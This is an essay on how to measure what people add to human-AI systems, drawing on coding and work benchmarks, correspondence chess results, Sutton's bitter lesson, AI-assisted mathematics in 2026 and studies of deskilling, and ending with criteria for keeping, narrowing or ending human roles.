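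*AI should not be an imitation game*, a project page from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, writes the performance of a person and an AI working together as Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. It recommends that evaluations report the performance of the person alone, f(0, L), the AI alone, f(K, 0), and both together, f(K, L), along with how much each extra minute of human time adds.

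Measuring how much accuracy each extra minute of a person's time adds is often more useful than measuring the total gain from involving people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gets 88% of cases right without a person, 90% with one minute of a person's time per case and 91% with five. The first minute adds two points, and each of the next four adds a quarter of a point on average. An organisation could then cut the review to a minute and use the saved time for something else.

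This measure can miss what people contribute to a centaur system. L counts time spent on the task being scored, but a pharmacist writes a rule once and the system applies it to thousands of patients. Once the rules are in place, an extra minute per patient may add nothing, even though the rules are indispensable. The proposal doesn't include the frozen version of the system that would reveal this.

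Centaur evaluations are still rare. The lab attributes this to the cost of studies with people, the difficulty of reproducing them, and machine-learning teams' inexperience with experimental design. It was still preparing its own evaluations when it published the page. Simulated people would be cheaper, but the lab warns that no simulator is widely trusted yet.

### What existing tests include

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) ran three of the five versions on programming tasks. Forty-five students and recent graduates, all regular users of coding agents, each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub's Copilot assistant. They passed 18.9% of tasks alone and 31.1% with Copilot. Claude Sonnet 4, working without a person, passed 0.67%. On the hardest tasks, people's pass rate rose from 6.7% alone to 23.3% with Copilot.

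The selection of tasks guaranteed much of this synergy. Luo and colleagues kept a task template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its instances and several leading models each solved at most 10%. They deliberately made tasks hard for models by including vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code. The benchmark therefore shows that people can help on tasks that mid-2025 models fail, but it doesn't measure how often such tasks come up at work. The AI also helped the participants, 51% of whom said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that it proposed.

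CentaurEval has no condition in which the agent works alone with a written record of the person's help. When a person explains a vague requirement to the agent, that clarification is knowledge somebody could write down. Giving the agent the clarification without the person would show whether it needed a human collaborator or only a clearer description of the task.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compares having a model produce finished work with having it write advice for a worker, who then produces the work. The worker is a weaker AI model standing in for a person. Across seven realistic work tasks and ten runs, a panel of language models compared the results in pairs without knowing which system had produced them.

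On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the work best alone was not the best adviser. On three tasks, the worker ranked higher with no advice than with advice from any model. Averaged over all seven, only one model's advice was better than none. These results are good evidence against choosing an assistant by how well it works alone, but they provide little evidence about people. A weaker model probably knows few things that a stronger one doesn't, while a pharmacist may have seen the patient or heard about a new drug that morning. CentaurBench can measure something like augmentation, but its design gives the worker little chance to contribute knowledge of its own. *CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs AI agents with real workers instead.

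Another benchmark, *ASI-Bench* (2026), removes human knowledge in stages. It tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 60 scientific research tasks. The agents averaged a score of 50.91 with a detailed procedure and 29.10 with only the name of the method. They mostly needed help turning a method into a complete sequence of steps, and being told which method to use helped them far less. The strongest combination, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51.60 when it had to choose the method and plan the work itself. That is about the average score with the full procedure, so the best system may soon not need much of this human knowledge.

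The table shows which versions each test includes. The row for SkillsBench refers to its comparison of human-written and model-written instruction files.

| Test | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Frozen human knowledge | AI's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, 1,955 effect sizes | All | 171 | All | Not compared | Not compared |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
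| Wongchamcharoen and colleagues | Weaker model | Yes | Weaker model | No | No |
| *ASI-Bench* | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SkillsBench | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Studies of people at work tend to lack a comparison with the AI working alone, and studies of written knowledge don't involve people, so none of these tests can separate what experts wrote from what they add by being present.

### Why the result expires

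Luo and colleagues call the need for collaboration "model-relative", because tasks that need a person now may not need one later. Their setup had no access to GPT-5, and several generations of stronger models have followed.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) works out where a partnership stops paying when people overlook how much their information overlaps with the AI's. Let r be the strength of the AI's evidence relative to the person's, and λ the overlap. For a person who takes the AI's evidence at face value, its formulas reduce to two conditions:

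- The pair beats the person alone if r > 2λ − 1.
- The pair beats the AI alone if 1 + r − 2λr² > 0.

With an overlap of 0.5, the pair beats both partners until r, the strength of the AI's evidence relative to the person's, reaches about 1.6. With an overlap of 0.75, it does so only when r is between 0.5 and about 1.2. With an overlap of 1, it never does. At an overlap of 0.5, an upgrade that moves r from 1.5 to 1.7 therefore takes the pair from beating both partners to doing worse than the AI alone, even though the person works as before.

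Repeating the whole test for every new model would be expensive, because two of its versions need people to work through every case. The other three don't, so a builder can rerun those for each release and bring people back only when the AI alone, or the AI with its own knowledge, gets close to the full system's last score. A changed policy or a new drug is also a reason to rerun the test, even if the model stays the same.

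### What chess shows

Chess has the longest record of people and machines playing as teams. Two amateurs won the first in a series of eight freestyle tournaments, which ran from 2005 to 2008 with €132,000 in prizes. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the chess engine Rybka, won two of the others. The human partners decided which engine to trust in which position, had it search promising moves more deeply, prepared openings from databases, and chose between moves that the engine rated equal. In 2017, an engine playing without a human partner won a large freestyle tournament, and the best human-engine team came third.

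Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, now provides better evidence. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines in most events, so nearly all its strong games are between human-engine teams. The champions' margins have shrunk.

| World championship final | Champion | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 1965–1968 | Hans Berliner | 12 |
| 24th, 2009–2011 | Marjan Šemrl | 6 |
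| 29th, 2015–2018 | Aleksandr Dronov | 3 |
| 32nd, 2020–2022 | Jon Edwards | 2 |

The figures for Šemrl and Dronov come from the ICCF's tables for the *World Championship 24 Final* and the *World Championship 29 Final*. Edwards (2023), *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, gives the other two and adds that an opponent's clerical error decided one of Edwards's two wins.

About 95% of correspondence chess games between top-rated players end in a draw, largely because of engines, according to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025). The ICCF had to replace its rating system in 2023 because ratings barely moved when almost nobody won. In the 32nd world championship final, 119 of 136 games were draws, according to the forum post *32nd iccf wc statistics*. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and without that player's games,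 116 of 120 were draws.

The 33rd final was closer still, with ten players sharing the title. It had produced 55 draws and no wins by late November 2023, according to *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum thread started by Uski (2023). Nine wins appeared the next month, after the finalist Dronov had died with games unfinished.

Edwards thinks that people still contribute. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he denies that the best computers simply won, and describes his new moves and long manoeuvres as "human inspired and directed" and checked by computer. An earlier game shows what people used to contribute. Engines of the time favoured a line that left White a pawn up but led to a certain draw. Edwards saw this, played a rook move that the standard book didn't mention, and won.

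He is much less hopeful against newer engines. In the 32nd final he devised a four-step plan against Sergey Osipov, and forcing one pawn forward took 37 moves. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw, so he tried something else and still drew. He thinks slow manoeuvring of this kind may be the main hope left for human players.

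Draw rates suggest that the human partner adds very little, but they could hide a small advantage. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) reports a draw rate of 95% both between top engines and between top correspondence players, compared with up to 65–75% between elite players without engines. If chess is a draw with good play, a team that plays slightly better than its engine will still mostly draw. The missing test is an unattended engine playing in a championship final on the same hardware as the human-engine teams. The hardware should match because Edwards had very powerful machines, which might explain a champion's edge.

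Chess engines have changed how people play without them. Stockfish, a free engine that runs on a laptop, adopted a neural network in September 2020. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) found that in 36 of the next 38 months, the share of draws in classical chess was higher than in any month before the pandemic. Players prepare with engines and make fewer mistakes, so people still benefit from engines even though they no longer help them play better.

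### The bitter lesson

Chess is also the first example in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI. Sutton describes a pattern that he sees in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision:

1. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program.
2. The program improves, which is satisfying and encourages more of the same.
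3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way.
4. A general method that can use much more computation, through search or learning, overtakes it.

Since computation keeps getting cheaper, he expects the pattern to repeat. Chess has continued to fit the pattern since he wrote. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself from the rules alone, beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. At the time, Stockfish judged positions with formulas that people had written and tuned. It later switched to a neural network, which made those formulas less useful, and its developers deleted them in 2023. People still write its search code, but they keep a change only if it does well in thousands of test games.

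One argument for relying on people is that many fields have little data. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear result, but a hospital can't run trials in such numbers. This is a good reason for people to supply knowledge today, but it weakens as models learn more from text. A model that can read the trial report on a new drug might write the dosing rule as quickly as the pharmacist. The performance gap between the frozen human rules and the model's own rules measures how far the argument still holds.

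Another reply is that computation can't determine what people want, such as how long a shop's refund period should be. Sutton's examples all had an agreed goal, such as winning a game or transcribing speech correctly, so his argument is about reaching goals rather than choosing them. A model could still predict many preferences from past behaviour, so this reply is a stronger case for people making the decisions than for people writing every sentence they now put in an instruction file.

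The third reply is that somebody must be accountable to the patient for a wrong dose, and a readable rule with a named author makes that easier. This justifies keeping a person involved, but it doesn't show that the person makes the answers better. If the AI with its own rules doses as well as the full system, an accountable pharmacist is providing human oversight, and should have the time and authority to do it well.

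Sutton's lesson also applies more to some uses of knowledge than to others. A rule that shapes training can hold a network back when better data arrive, but a maximum dose checked after the model answers doesn't limit what the model can learn, and removing it later takes one edit. Even a builder who expects Sutton to be right in ten years may want the rules now, as long as they are easy to remove.

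### Mathematics in 2026

It is harder to show that people are essential in mathematics than in medicine, because a computer can check a proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks.

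People supplied at least three things:

- The problem. Riemann posed it, and generations of mathematicians established why it matters and what would follow from it.
- The direction. Alpöge guided the approach for part of the way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".
- The reading of the formal statement. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement written in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, which is a far smaller job than reading the proof.

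It is unclear how essential the human direction was. To measure this, someone would have to give the same model only the statement to be proved and the same computing budget, then let it work without human help. The model would also have to be one that had not seen the finished proof.

OpenAI's release a month earlier comes closer to an AI-alone version. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them with almost no direction. People had chosen the problems, which other people had posed.

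People still had to read many of these manuscripts. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% came with checkable proof code, leaving about 400 without it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, which a proof assistant would normally catch if someone had stated the theorem correctly.

The release doesn't show that human guidance has become useless. A mathematician might have helped solve some of the other 3,600 problems by suggesting an approach, and a second run with such suggestions on a random half of them would measure how much this helps. For now, the most secure human contributions are choosing which questions are worth answering and checking that a formal statement expresses the intended question. Both take far less time than proving theorems used to, so people could remain essential without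 many of them being needed.

### When people lose the skill

A removal test can go wrong because the system has changed the people in it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared only examinations done without the tool, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

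The 6-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload between the two periods could explain it. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the tool was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

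Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who mostly had it write the code.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems than the control group, but scored 17% lower in a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints based on teachers' notes about each problem largely removed this harm, but didn't raise exam scores above the control group's.

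These studies concern people who do the task themselves. Nobody has shown that writing rules has the same effect, but pharmacists who stop choosing doses see fewer of the unusual cases that lead to new rules. If their skill fades, the "human alone" score falls, augmentation looks larger, and the benefit of having them present shrinks. The hospital could then conclude that it never needed pharmacists, even though its own system had made them less useful.

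A remedy is to have people do a random sample of cases without the system and track their results over time. Reliably detecting a fall from 28% to 22% takes about 800 examinations in each period, so a hospital would need to pool several doctors' records. These cases also provide the "human alone" scores for the next removal test.

### Keeping, narrowing or ending the human role

An organisation should set its criteria before it sees the results, because everyone involved has a stake in the outcome. The comparisons support different decisions.

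| Result on new cases | Decision |
|---|---|
| The full system clearly beats the frozen rules, the AI's own rules and both partners alone | Keep people on individual cases and on the rules |
| The frozen rules match the full system but beat the AI's own rules | Stop routine checking, and have people maintain the rules |
| People add something only for an identifiable group of cases | Send them those cases and automate the rest |
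| The AI alone, or with its own rules, matches the full system | End the human role in producing answers, once the conditions below hold |

To judge whether a model matches the pharmacists, the hospital has to decide how large a loss in performance it would accept and test enough cases to rule out a larger one. With 1,000 cases, a difference of one or two points is often noise. The hospital also has to score rare and dangerous cases separately, because a model can match the pharmacists overall and still fail most dialysis patients.

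The gain also has to be worth people's time. If pharmacists spend five minutes on each of 2,000 patients and raise accuracy by one percentage point, they spend about 167 hours to correct 20 doses, or roughly eight hours per corrected dose. Eight hours is worth spending to prevent a fatal error, but hard to justify for one that would have caused mild nausea.

Before ending the role, the hospital should get the same result in at least two successive tests, the second on cases from a later period. It also needs someone who can still do the work if the system fails, and a way to notice early failures that takes little work, such as the random sample of cases done by hand. Removing people from one ward first and comparing it with the others is a fairer test than removing them from every ward at once.

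Even if the AI clearly performs better in tests, someone still has to decide what the system is for, which errors are worse than others, and when a policy has changed. Where the law requires a person to make the decision, the organisation should describe the role as oversight and test whether the person catches planted errors, instead of assuming that the person improves the answers.
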